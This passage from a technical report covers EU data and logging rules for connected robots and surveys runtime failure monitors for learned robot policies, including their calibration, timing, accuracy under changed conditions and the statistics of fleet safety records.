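The Data Act, an EU law on data from connected products, affects who controls the rest. As adopted in 2023, it gives the user a right to free access to the data the product generates. For version A, the user is the warehouse operator, which could also have the data sent to a repair company or a safety consultant. The right covers raw data such as joint positions, but probably not a monitor's scores, because the act excludes information that a company derives from the data through substantial further processing. Manufacturers that count as small enterprises are generally exempt from these duties.

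The Data Act also allows the manufacturer to use non-personal data from the robot only under a contract with the user. A monitoring plan therefore depends on the customer's agreement even when the data identify nobody. An injured worker is usually not the "user" under the act, but can request their own personal data under data protection law.

### Logging standards and event recorders

EN 50742 will probably be the first European standard for these logs. In April 2026, the European Commission recorded that publication was planned for October and that work was under way to get the standard cited before January 2027. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, the final draft was still in its formal vote on 5 October.

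The standard will cover the tracing log but not the decision data under point (b). The Commission's guide to the regulation has the same gap. IBF Solutions reports that on 5 November the Commission's expert group approved a chapter on section 1.1.9 and points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1, but the text on AI safety functions was still unfinished. A manufacturer of a robot with a learned detector may therefore have detailed advice in January 2027 on logging software updates but none on what to record when the detector misses a person.

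The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for a logging standard to support the AI Act. The related international project, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging for all AI systems and reached the draft-for-comment stage in 2025. Even when finished, a logging standard that must also suit uses such as credit scoring may not help much with robots. It could specify how to describe an event and its time, but it is unlikely to settle how many seconds of video from before a collision a robot should save.

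In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, that continuously stores sensor data and relevant internal states. EU machinery law does not require such a recorder, but a standard one would let investigators read logs from different manufacturers' robots without needing each company's engineers to interpret them.

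Cars offer a precedent. The EU has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. They store data such as speed and braking from about the last five seconds before a crash, and authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis. Five seconds would often be too short for a robot with a learned policy. If the robot scalds someone, the relevant decision may have come a minute earlier, when it picked up the kettle in another part of the kitchen.

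## Detecting failures while the robot runs

A robot that saves video only around alarms needs a way to trigger those alarms. Conventional safety functions respond to distance, speed and force, so they don't trigger an alarm when an arm picks up the wrong bottle or lets a cup slip. A runtime monitor checks for such failures while the policy is acting. After an alarm, the robot can stop, retry, ask a person for help or just save the recording.

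Several times a second, most monitors compute a failure score, a number that should be higher when the policy is failing, and compare it with a threshold. Monitors differ mainly in what they compute the score from, which may be camera images, planned actions, the policy's internal activations or a prediction of the next few moments.

### From a score to an alarm

Let *s*ₜ be the failure score at time *t*, and let *S* be the highest score in a run, meaning one attempt at a task. The monitor raises an alarm if *S* exceeds a threshold τ. If the threshold is too low, the robot keeps stopping for nothing, and if it is too high, the monitor misses failures. Developers usually choose τ by conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs only successful runs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use a simple version:

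1. The developer collects *n* successful runs that played no part in training the monitor, and notes *S* for each.
2. The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm in a successful run.
3. The rank of the threshold is *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. The threshold τ is the *k*-th lowest of the *n* scores.

With 99 successful runs and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so τ is the 95th lowest score. If the robot then completes a hundredth run successfully under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 runs. It exceeds τ only if it is one of the five highest, which has a probability of 5 in 100.

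The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the developer could have collected. For any one set, the actual false alarm rate will usually be between 2 and 10%. The developer needs at least 19 successful runs for α = 0.05 and at least 99 for α = 0.01, because with fewer the rank *k* is larger than *n*.

The assumption that conditions match those at calibration is a strong one. If a customer's warehouse is darker than the place where the developer calibrated the monitor, scores may be higher throughout and the false alarm rate may be far above 5%. The method also does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that produced random scores would stay within the 5% limit on false alarms but catch only 5% of failures.

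Scores often rise and fall in the course of a normal task, for example when the gripper touches an object. Many monitors therefore use a threshold that changes over the run:

τₜ = μₜ + *q* · *m*ₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of successful runs at time *t*, and *m*ₜ is how much those scores vary at that time. To find *q*, the developer takes each calibration run's largest deviation from the average, measured in units of *m*ₜ, and applies the same rank rule to those deviations.

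Calibrating every moment separately means that each moment adds another chance of a false alarm. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that a monitor catches and the share of successful runs in which it raises no alarm. On one policy, separate thresholds brought the average alarm forward from 45% to 15% of the way through the run but lowered balanced accuracy from 74% to 62%, where guessing would score 50%.

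### What counts as a failure

In all the experiments described here, a run fails if the robot does not complete its task. Most of the researchers label only the outcome of the whole run, because marking the moment when it went wrong takes a person much longer. Some of the real-robot tasks in *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) are closer to what worries a safety engineer. The robot has to move an open bag of candy without spilling any, and pick up one spoon without pushing another off the plate.

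None of these definitions is about injury. If an arm bumps a worker and then puts the box on the shelf, the run counts as a success. A developer who calibrated the monitor on such runs would set the threshold so that the monitor usually raises no alarm for bumps. A manufacturer could label its own runs by harm instead, but it would have few harmful runs to learn from.

Besides balanced accuracy, many papers report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50% is again no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. AUC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scores, but it does not show how many alarms a customer would see.

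### Scores for unfamiliar situations

The oldest idea is to measure how unusual the robot's situation is. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train their monitor, FAIL-Detect, only on successful demonstrations. They argue that nobody can list all the ways to fail. For example, a single policy that had to put a square on a peg failed by dropping the square early or late, setting it down at several different tilts, or never picking it up.

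One of the scores Xu and colleagues tested comes from random network distillation. The developer creates a network with random weights and freezes it, then trains another network to imitate its output on the successful demonstrations. The imitation is worse on unfamiliar inputs, so the difference between the two outputs serves as the failure score. Xu and colleagues got better results from their own score, logpZO. They train a network to transform familiar observations into values that look like random noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to come out much further from zero, and the score is the squared length of the result.

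Both scores are fast to compute. In a speed test by Liu and colleagues, a policy took 67 milliseconds to compute its next actions. Random network distillation added about 16 milliseconds, and logpZO added about 10.

However, an unfamiliar situation does not always lead to failure. Xu and colleagues had a person pull at a towel while a robot was folding it, started the robot with a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, and gave a robot trained on white and grey towels a green one to wipe up a spill. The robot could still succeed in each case. A monitor that responds only to novelty will therefore raise many of its alarms when the policy is working.

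Two later monitors are meant to narrow what counts as unusual. RC-NF, from 2026, tracks how objects move in relation to the robot's own state, so the background affects it less. It needs separate software to find the objects, and Liu and colleagues could not include it in their comparison because its code was not yet public. FIPER, from 2025, combines novelty with uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, it draws many action chunks from the policy for the same scene and calculates how widely they differ. Drawing 32 chunks brought the total time to 225 milliseconds, more than three times as long as the policy takes alone.

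### Changes of plan

A policy usually plans more actions than it carries out before planning again. It might output sixteen actions, carry out eight and then compute a new plan, so the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If the two plans agree over those moments, the policy is probably behaving consistently. The robot may be about to fumble if they disagree, such as when the old plan reached for a cup's handle and the new one reaches for its rim.

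Agia and colleagues developed this idea in Sentinel, a monitor first published in 2024. At each step, Sentinel samples many chunks and measures the statistical distance between the new set and the previous one where they overlap. The researchers tested it on tasks such as closing a box in simulation and tucking in a chair with a real robot. Sampling repeatedly from a large policy takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues found that the calculation took 224 milliseconds with 32 samples, including the policy's own computation time.

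ActProbe avoids the repeated sampling by using only the chunks that the policy has already produced. If the policy carries out *r* of the *H* actions in each chunk, Huang and colleagues compute the disagreement as

*c*ₜ = average over *i* of ‖*a*(*t* + *i* | *t* − *r*) − *a*(*t* + *i* | *t*)‖²

where *a*(*j* | *t*) is the action that the policy planned at time *t* for time *j*, and *i* runs over the *H* − *r* moments that both plans cover (the published formula also divides by the number of action dimensions). They add the overall size of the planned movement, because large corrections often precede a failure. A small network with about 24,000 weights reads these two numbers over time, together with the task description, and outputs a probability of failure. Each calculation takes about 3 milliseconds. Unlike FAIL-Detect, ActProbe needs failed runs as well as successful ones for training.

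In simulation, ActProbe was good at detecting failures early. After the first quarter of a run, its AUC averaged 74% on tasks it had not seen in training, compared with 65% for its strongest overall rival. It did much worse on a real humanoid robot. Huang and colleagues trained the monitor in simulation and tested it on two picking tasks, with twelve runs each. It correctly raised an alarm on a failure or stayed silent on a success in six runs of one task and five of the other. That total of eleven is slightly below the twelve a coin toss would average. One rival monitor was right in only one of the 24 runs, and another in five.

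*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) also compares successive plans, but divides the disagreement between them by the speed of the planned movement, because a centimetre of disagreement matters more when the robot is inserting a plug than when it is swinging its arm across a table. It also averages the score over time, since a single change of plan may be justified. This score worked best on tasks where a failing robot moved in rapid jerks.

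A monitor that compares overlapping plans cannot detect a mistake that the robot makes consistently. For example, a robot that has misunderstood its instruction may carry the wrong bottle to the sink while its plans stay consistent. Policies that output one action at a time have no overlapping plans to compare, although ActProbe can use the difference between successive actions instead.

### Reading the policy's internal features

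A second network can learn which patterns in a policy's internal activations, or features, tend to accompany failure. *SAFE* (2025) found that when a policy was failing at different tasks, its features moved into the same region, which the paper calls a "failure zone". In one run, the features entered this zone only after the robot dropped a pot.

The SAFE monitor is a network of one or two layers that takes the features from the policy's last layer and outputs a failure score. It learns from successful and failed runs. Because the policy has already computed the features, the monitor adds less than a millisecond. SAFE was tested in simulation and on a real Franka arm. The tests on the real arm covered thirteen tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, or 780 runs in total. In those tests, one version of SAFE beat every alternative, and the other did about as well as the best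 of them.

SAFE's training has a weakness. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it next to the bowl, most of the run was fine, but the training data label all of it as a failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, therefore compare only the highest score in a failed run with the highest in a successful one. For each such pair, they train the network to reduce

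max(0, *m* − *S*(failed) + *S*(successful))

which is zero once the failed run's peak is higher by at least the margin *m*. Another part of the training finds the sharpest rise in the failed run's scores and pushes the scores before it down and those after it up. The monitor thus learns roughly when failures begin, although nobody has marked the time.

On a real xArm 6 robot, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 97% on two groups of familiar tasks, one with cubes and one in a toy kitchen. One version of SAFE reached 99% with the cubes but only 78% in the kitchen. Park and colleagues averaged all these figures over generous thresholds, which allow false alarms in 15, 20 and 25% of successful runs.

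Bhardwaj and colleagues use the internal features in a simpler way, to estimate how much of the task remains. They train a linear formula, which they call a progress probe, on successful demonstrations, where the correct answer falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The failure score is the difference between the estimate and the expected value:

*s*ₜ = (estimated share remaining) − (1 − *t*/*T*)

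Here *T* is the average length of a successful run. If that is 20 seconds, 25% of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the probe estimates that 60% remains, the robot is behind schedule and the score is 0.35. The calculation takes 0.026 milliseconds and needs no data from failed runs.

Half of 600 simulated runs across six tasks failed. The probe caught 64% of the failures and raised false alarms in 5% of the successful runs. It caught none in the first quarter of the run and 19% by the halfway point. On a real Franka arm, with 20 runs of each of six tasks, the AUC for telling failed moments from good ones was 78% overall, but only 26%, much worse than guessing, for pouring coffee beans without spilling any. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the policy's features much. But the AUC for the same task was 84% when they left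 that task out of the training data, which suggests that 20 runs are too few for a reliable figure.

Seligmann and colleagues combine their comparison of plans with a novelty score for the internal features. They compute the average μ and the spread Σ of the features over the training data. The score for new features *f* is

*d*² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

This is a squared distance in which deviations count more in directions where the features rarely vary. Preparation takes about an hour per task, and monitoring slows the policy by only 1 to 2%. On six real tasks with about 80 runs each, this score worked well when the robot kept retrying a movement or fell back on a default one, and the comparison of plans worked well when the robot jerked. Only the combination worked across nearly all tasks. The results still varied a lot. For one policy, the area under the precision-recall curve (100%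 for a perfect monitor) was 96% for stacking a T-shaped block and 63% for handling cups.

All these monitors except the plan comparisons need access to the policy's internals. A start-up that licenses a policy from another company and runs it over the internet may get only the actions, in which case it can't use SAFE, Hide-and-Seek or the progress probe.

### Judging progress from video

A vision-language model can watch the robot's camera images and answer a question such as "Is the robot making progress?" Agia added such a model to Sentinel to catch policies that do the wrong thing while their plans stay consistent, a failure that comparing plans cannot detect. The approach works with any policy, and the model can compare the images with the robot's instruction.

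Speed is the main problem. Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. It took 2.3 seconds per judgment, long enough for a person to walk about 3.5 metres. Its balanced accuracy was 71%, compared with 84% for Hide-and-Seek, which takes about a millisecond. Larger and newer models may well be more accurate, but they are unlikely to be fast enough to stop a moving arm.

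Robometer, a model with four billion weights trained specifically to estimate robots' progress, takes 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to run, depending on the hardware and the number of images. Without further training, it caught 33% of failures in simulated tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, at a false alarm rate of 5%. After training on 300 successful and 300 failed runs from the same policy, it caught 72%, compared with 64% for the progress probe.

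Liu and colleagues found that Robometer sometimes gave high progress scores to runs that had failed, perhaps because it missed small visual details. For example, a cup on the edge of a coaster looks much like a cup fully on it. Vision-language models are therefore more promising for detecting mistakes that are obvious to a person who knows the instruction than for detecting small physical errors.

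### Predicting the result of an action

The monitors described so far all check past events or the policy's currently planned actions. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action, so a monitor with one can assess a movement before the robot makes it.

ReAP, the monitor by Liu and colleagues, has two parts. The first, the detector, condenses the current camera images into a short list of numbers *v* and computes a risk *D*(*v*) between 0 and 1. It learns from successful and failed runs, with a target that stays at zero in successful runs and rises steadily from 0 to 1 in failed ones. The second part, the predictor, takes *v* and the planned action chunk *A* and estimates what *v* will be after the movement. In simplified form,

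*v*(predicted) = *v* + *g*(*v*, *A*)

where *g* is the trained network. The monitor then computes *D* for the predicted values and raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high. It never has to generate an image of the future, which keeps it fast. The detector takes 10 milliseconds and can run without waiting for the policy, and the predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the policy's own calculation.

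The predictor uses the planned action. When Liu and colleagues gave it actions from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. In a simulated test with 75 failed runs, the predictor caught 17 failures that the detector missed, and missed four that the detector caught. In one run, the gripper rotated too far during a grasp, and only the predictor raised an alarm.

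Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real two-armed robot, with 40 test runs for each of three tasks. Balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. The robot recorded the alarms but did not act on them, so the experiment did not test whether stopping at those moments would have prevented anything.

Two other world-model monitors from 2026 are Foresight and ContactGuard. Foresight starts from a network trained on general video and takes about 184 milliseconds per check. ContactGuard predicts just as the gripper closes, before it touches the object, and takes about 19 milliseconds. The teams used different hardware, so the two times are not directly comparable.

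### Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm is of little use for prevention if it comes after the cup has hit the floor. Accuracy figures can hide how late an alarm comes. A failed run normally continues until a time limit, and an alarm near the end, when the robot is obviously still fumbling, counts as much as an early one.

Liu and colleagues measured the delay by having a vision-language model estimate when each failure began. They used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tabletop tasks in a simulator, with two policies, OpenVLA and π₀. FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy on OpenVLA, 81%, but on average its alarms came almost half a run after the failure began. ReAP's alarms came before the failure began, on average by 8% of the run on OpenVLA and 5% on π₀. The failed runs lasted 535 steps, so at 20 steps a second ReAP would give about two seconds' warning on OpenVLA and just over one on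 π₀. These averages leave out the failures that ReAP missed, about one in five, and the estimated starting times are only approximate.

A monitor can easily raise alarms early if false alarms don't matter. Diff-DAgger, a monitor based on the policy's own prediction error, caught 99% of failures on π₀ and on average detected them earlier than ReAP. Its balanced accuracy of 53% implies that it also raised an alarm in about 93% of successful runs.

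The training labels affect timing too. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of SAFE with the usual labels, which mark every moment of a failed run as a failure, its balanced accuracy was 80%. The average alarm came 93% of the way through the run, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end. With labels that rise over the run, the average alarm came at 64%, but balanced accuracy fell to 69%. A manufacturer might prefer the usual labels if it wants clips for later analysis, or the rising labels if it wants the robot to stop.

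### New tasks and new policies

Customers will give a robot instructions that its maker never tried. Researchers imitate this by leaving some tasks out of the monitor's training data and then testing it on those tasks. The table shows results from simulation, averaged across policies where a paper tested several.

| Monitor | Tested by | Measure | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
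| logpZO (novelty) | Bhardwaj and colleagues | AUC | 90% | 63% |
| Progress probe | Bhardwaj and colleagues | AUC | 91% | 90% |
| SAFE | *SAFE* | AUC | 81% | 78% |
| ActProbe | Huang and colleagues | AUC after a quarter of the run | 76% | 74% |
| Hide-and-Seek, OpenVLA | Park and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 85% | 83% |
| Hide-and-Seek, π₀.₅ | Park and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 86% | 71% |
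| ReAP, OpenVLA | Liu and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 77% | 68% |

Novelty scores degrade most on new tasks because everything about a new task is unfamiliar. Monitors that estimate progress or compare plans degrade less. There are fewer results from real robots, but Hide-and-Seek still reached 91% on new cube tasks and 97% on new kitchen tasks.

These tests are easier than a real deployment. The new tasks use the same robot in the same simulator or laboratory, often with similar objects. For ReAP, Liu and colleagues also calibrated the thresholds on successful runs of the new tasks. A manufacturer could not do this for tasks that customers have not yet thought of.

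A manufacturer that updates its policy every month also needs to know whether the old monitor still works. A policy's internal features change with its weights, so a monitor that reads them may need new training each time. ReAP does not read these features, and Liu and colleagues moved it from one policy to another without adjusting it. Its balanced accuracy fell from 87 to 82% on π₀ and from 77 to 68% on OpenVLA. When Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on GR00T and tested it on π₀.₅, its AUC was between 58 and 70%. Two versions of the same policy are probably more alike than these pairs, but a manufacturer would have to test that.

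### Choosing and combining monitors

Each type of monitor misses certain failures, so a manufacturer may combine several. If two monitors each have a false alarm probability of at most α, and the robot reacts to either, the combined false alarm probability is at most 2α. To keep the total at 5%, the manufacturer would have to calibrate each monitor to 2.5%, which makes both less sensitive.

ReAP's two parts show the trade-off. In one test, Liu and colleagues set α to 15% for each part. With OpenVLA, reacting to either alarm caught 62 of 75 failures and produced false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs, or 28%. Waiting for both alarms caught only 41 failures but reduced the false alarms to six. With π₀ and the same settings, reacting to either alarm caught 51 of 60 failures and produced three false alarms in 90 successful runs, or 3%. Such different rates at the same α are a reason to measure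 the false alarm rate on separate runs instead of relying on α, especially as Liu and colleagues' version of the calibration lacks the exact guarantee.

A manufacturer can also set a different response for each type of alarm. For version A, the warehouse robot with conventional protection, a novelty alarm might only save a clip, while a high predicted risk might pause the arm. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on their monitor alone for safety around people, and point out that none of the methods they compared offers formal safety guarantees.

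| Kind of failure | Example | Most suitable monitor | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar scene | Someone has moved a camera | Novelty score | Raises alarms when the policy is coping |
| Erratic movement | The arm keeps switching between two grasps | Comparison of successive plans | Needs overlapping plans to work well |
| Stalling or endless retries | The gripper closes on air again and again | Progress probe, or novelty of internal features | Often late, because falling behind takes time |
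| Visible physical error | A mug tips over | Classifier trained on failed runs | Needs failed runs, and may miss a small spill |
| Bad next move | The gripper is about to turn too far | World model | Needs failed runs, and looks only a short way ahead |
| Confident mistake | The robot fetches bleach instead of vinegar | Vision-language model | May take seconds, and misses fine detail |
| Harm during a successful task | The arm bumps a worker, then shelves the box | None of these as tested | The training data count the run as a success |

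## Testing whether monitoring is good enough

An assessor cannot tell from a monitor's published accuracy whether it would protect anyone, because the published tests count unfinished tasks rather than injuries. Before relying on a monitor, a notified body or the manufacturer's safety engineer would want to know whether it responds to danger, how often it would disturb customers with false alarms, whether it still works after the robot is moved or updated, and how much a fleet's accident-free record proves.

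### Danger and task failure

The *ForesightSafety-VLA* benchmark (2026) sorts runs into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. A monitor trained only on task outcomes flags safe failures but misses unsafe successes.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often unsafe behaviour and task failure occur together. They applied eight kinds of safety rule to simulated runs, including limits of 200 newtons on contact force, 5 millimetres on the movement of uninvolved objects and 15 degrees on the tilt of a carried object. Across 18,000 runs, 58% of failed runs and 22% of successful runs broke a rule. Because most runs succeeded, about 3,300 of the roughly 5,000 unsafe runs were successes. A perfect detector of task failure would have missed two thirds of the unsafe runs, and about 40% of its alarms would have been for runs that broke no rule.

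Many of these violations are minor, such as pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres. In one kitchen task, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, so the rule may be too strict for that task. But the problem also occurs outside simulation. In a small trial on a real robot arm, Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, built 97 simulated tasks, each designed to have an easy but unsafe solution. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can with a bottle standing on it. About 71% of the successful runs by four policies were unsafe, but because the tasks were designed this way, the figure is a poor guide to ordinary work. The study's automatic checks are more useful to an assessor. In 240 runs that people also judged from video, the checks found 99% of the violations the reviewers saw, and the reviewers agreed with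 96% of the violations the checks flagged. However, the checks use exact positions and contact forces from the simulator, which a robot in a warehouse does not have.

Neither benchmark includes people, but *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) puts an animated person next to a simulated robot in 37 tabletop tasks. The person might help, pick up an object the robot needs, or do something else nearby. Four learned policies hit the person in 10 to 21% of runs. The most successful policy, π₀, finished 19% of its tasks without a collision and hit the person in 21% of runs. An older policy, ACT, finished only 10% but had the fewest collisions, at 10%. A scripted controller that received the person's exact position and current activity finished 99% and never hit anyone, so the collisions were avoidable.

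Zhou and colleagues recorded whether the robot touched the person but not how hard, and a light touch may be harmless. Still, a manufacturer could use such labels to train and test a monitor on contact with people. The manufacturer should also exclude runs in which the robot completed its task unsafely from those it uses to set the alarm threshold.

An assessor can ask for staged hazards on the real robot, such as a dummy hand in the arm's path or an open container of cold water. If the monitor catches all of 29 staged hazards, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of hazards like these, because a monitor that caught only 90% would have a 0.9²⁹ = 4.7% chance of a perfect score. If the monitor misses one, the same conclusion requires 46 staged hazards. Showing with the same confidence that it catches at least 99% requires 299 without a miss. These results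 apply only to the types of hazard that were staged.

The test should also measure when the alarm comes. In Fan and colleagues' data, contact forces typically exceeded the limit for 200 milliseconds at most, with little gradual build-up. A monitor that reacts only when the force rises can record a hard knock but has almost no time to prevent it. A tilted cup usually stays tilted for longer, which gives the robot more time to react.

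### What 5% false alarms means for a fleet

Even with a false alarm rate of 5% per task, a robot that performs one task a minute would raise about three false alarms an hour. The example fleet of 500 robots runs two million hours a year in total, so it would raise about six million false alarms a year.

Suppose that one task in 10,000 is hazardous and the monitor catches 90% of those. With *h* for the share of hazardous tasks, *d* for the share of hazards caught and *f* for the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

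*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

In 10,000 tasks, the monitor raises about 500 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in 556 is real. Over a year, it would catch 10,800 hazardous tasks and miss 1,200. Earlier examples used a rate of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. For events that rare, about one alarm in 333,000 would be real.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm.

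| Response to each alarm | Yearly cost of six million false alarms |
| --- | --- |
| Stop until a worker restarts the robot, taking two minutes | 200,000 robot-hours, or 10% of working time |
| Pause for ten seconds | About 17,000 robot-hours, or 0.8% of working time |
| Save a 60-second clip from three cameras | 270 TB, or about $65,000 to store for a year at $20 per terabyte per month |
| Have a person review a clip for 30 seconds | 50,000 hours, or about 31 full-time reviewers |

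Stopping the robot completely is the least practical response. Workers who have restarted a robot after hundreds of needless stops will soon do it without looking, even when someone's hand is in the way. A short pause is much less disruptive, provided the robot can safely hold still with whatever it is carrying. Saving clips takes few resources, but they are of little use until someone looks at them.

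The manufacturer can set a much stricter threshold for human review. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the fleet would raise 120,000 false alarms a year, which would take about 1,000 hours to review. Calibrating such a threshold takes at least 999 successful runs. If the monitor then caught only half the hazards, about one alarm in 21 would be real, and reviewers would see about 6,000 hazardous tasks a year. That is plenty to learn what goes wrong, but a monitor that misses half the hazards would poorly protect people near the robot.

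A vision-language model could sort the clips first, but current models can misjudge whether a collision has occurred. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) found that models often described a wall or doorway correctly but failed to detect that the robot was touching it. They also raised alarms about people who were merely close by and had trouble with near misses. A manufacturer that uses such a model should have people check a random sample of the clips the model discards.

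### When conditions change

Conformal calibration guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed failures, and the guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the calibration runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which introduced the FIPER monitor, states the formal condition that the runs must be independent and come from the same distribution.

Robots in use rarely meet these conditions for long. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings or in operators' behaviour as reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold after deployment. Data from successive moments also tend to resemble each other, so they are not independent. Even under ideal conditions, some monitors have only an approximate false alarm level. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), for example,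 leaves out the correction for a finite number of calibration runs.

Recalibrating the threshold is easy enough that a manufacturer could repeat it at every site and after every update. For a 1% false alarm level, 99 runs are enough, which takes a robot less than two hours if each task lasts one minute. But someone would have to confirm that those runs were safe as well as successful.

Changing a monitor's threshold does not help if failed runs no longer score higher than successful ones, because the order of the scores stays the same. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on 434 recorded runs of four policies on real robot arms. On the task it had learned from, the monitor ranked a failed run above a successful one 62% of the time. On another task, with another version of the policy, it did so 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

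One remedy, software that detects the change and then retrains the monitor on recent runs, performed poorly in Jadhav and colleagues' simulations. In one set of tasks, the drift detector typically reacted 17 runs late, and in all six sets the retrained monitor was worse at ranking failures than the one left unchanged. Retraining discards what the monitor has learned, and a few dozen new runs are not enough to replace it.

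Jadhav and colleagues' own method adjusts only the monitor's last layer after each run, using that run's outcome. On the real-robot recordings, it ranked failures correctly 66% of the time after a switch. It was no better than the fixed monitor in the first ten runs but reached 71% in runs 21 to 30. In simulation, the false alarm rate was 8 to 9%, against a target of 10%, but it rose to between 19 and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. When nothing had changed, the method did slightly worse than the fixed monitor.

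The method requires a report after every run of whether the robot succeeded, and at a customer's site that information may be late, wrong or missing. It also learns to predict task failure, so it would need hazard labels to become a safety monitor. A monitor that keeps learning after the sale is self-evolving even on the narrow reading of that term, so a notified body would have to assess it if the manufacturer relied on it to protect people.

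Another approach is to prepare the monitor for change before the sale. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated a version of the SAFE monitor on runs with added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. On a real arm running π₀, its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 41 to 54%. But because most test runs failed, a rule that always predicted failure would have scored 73%. With another policy, the monitor's score rose from 75 to 81%, compared with 77% for the same rule. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee for arbitrary changes.

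Counting alarms is an easy way to detect change. A robot that works 77 hours a week performs about 4,600 one-minute tasks and, at a 5% false alarm rate, raises about 230 alarms. If the rate rose to 6%, it would raise about 280, which is more than chance would normally explain. An engineer still has to find the cause. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a loose camera mount needs repair, whereas repeated failures on a new type of bottle cap may call for more demonstrations. Retraining the policy in both cases could teach it to compensate for a machine that is wearing out.

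### What a clean record proves

A manufacturer may argue that its monitoring is good enough because nobody has been hurt. The strength of that argument depends on how long the fleet has run.

Suppose dangerous events occur at a constant rate of λ an hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

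e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

This is called the rule of three. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) derives the same factor for self-driving cars and shows that it rises to 9.21 for 99.99% confidence.

After a year without a dangerous event, the fleet's two million hours put an upper limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour on the rate of such events. Performance level d, the usual requirement for a robot's safety functions, allows only rates below 10⁻⁶. Showing that the fleet meets this limit would take three million hours without an event, or 18 months. Showing that it meets 10⁻⁷, the strict end of level d, would take 30 million hours, or 15 years. A single event during the test would raise the three million hours needed for the 10⁻⁶ limit to about 4.7 million.

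The software would have to stay the same throughout. If the manufacturer updates a learned detector every month, each version runs for only about 167,000 hours, and a month without failures gives a limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is in the range of level a, the lowest. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the same point about cars, where a software update would restart the validation. A manufacturer could argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence valid, but with a neural network it would have to show that the update had only small effects.

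The same paper suggests using separate sensing systems that each meet only a modest target, such as one failure in 10,000 hours. The fleet could demonstrate that rate in 30,000 hours of combined operation, which would take less than a week. This works only if the systems fail independently. Dust might block a camera and a laser scanner at the same moment, and showing that they almost never fail together could take as long as the test this approach was meant to replace.

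A record also includes only the events that someone noticed. If customers and sensors pick up half the dangerous events, the upper limit doubles. People may also prevent accidents without reporting that they did. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) warns that when a person approves a software agent's actions, a clean record may be evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent. Similarly, a warehouse may have no injuries because its staff have learned to step back whenever the robot turns.

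A fleet-wide average can hide a site where robots perform badly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 research robots in which some succeeded in most of their runs and others failed in most of theirs. Thirty faults occurred on only 22 of the robots. An assessor should therefore ask for results by site as well as for the whole fleet.

Bayesian statistics can shorten the test by counting the manufacturer's existing belief about the failure rate as evidence. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) represents that belief as a probability distribution over failure rates. In a simple case, the belief has the same effect as a million accident-free hours. Two million real accident-free hours then give a limit of 3/(3 million) = 10⁻⁶, so the manufacturer can claim the threshold of level d after one year instead of 18 months. Because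 a third of this evidence is assumed, an assessor should ask where the assumption came from and recalculate the limit without it.

### Near misses and early warning

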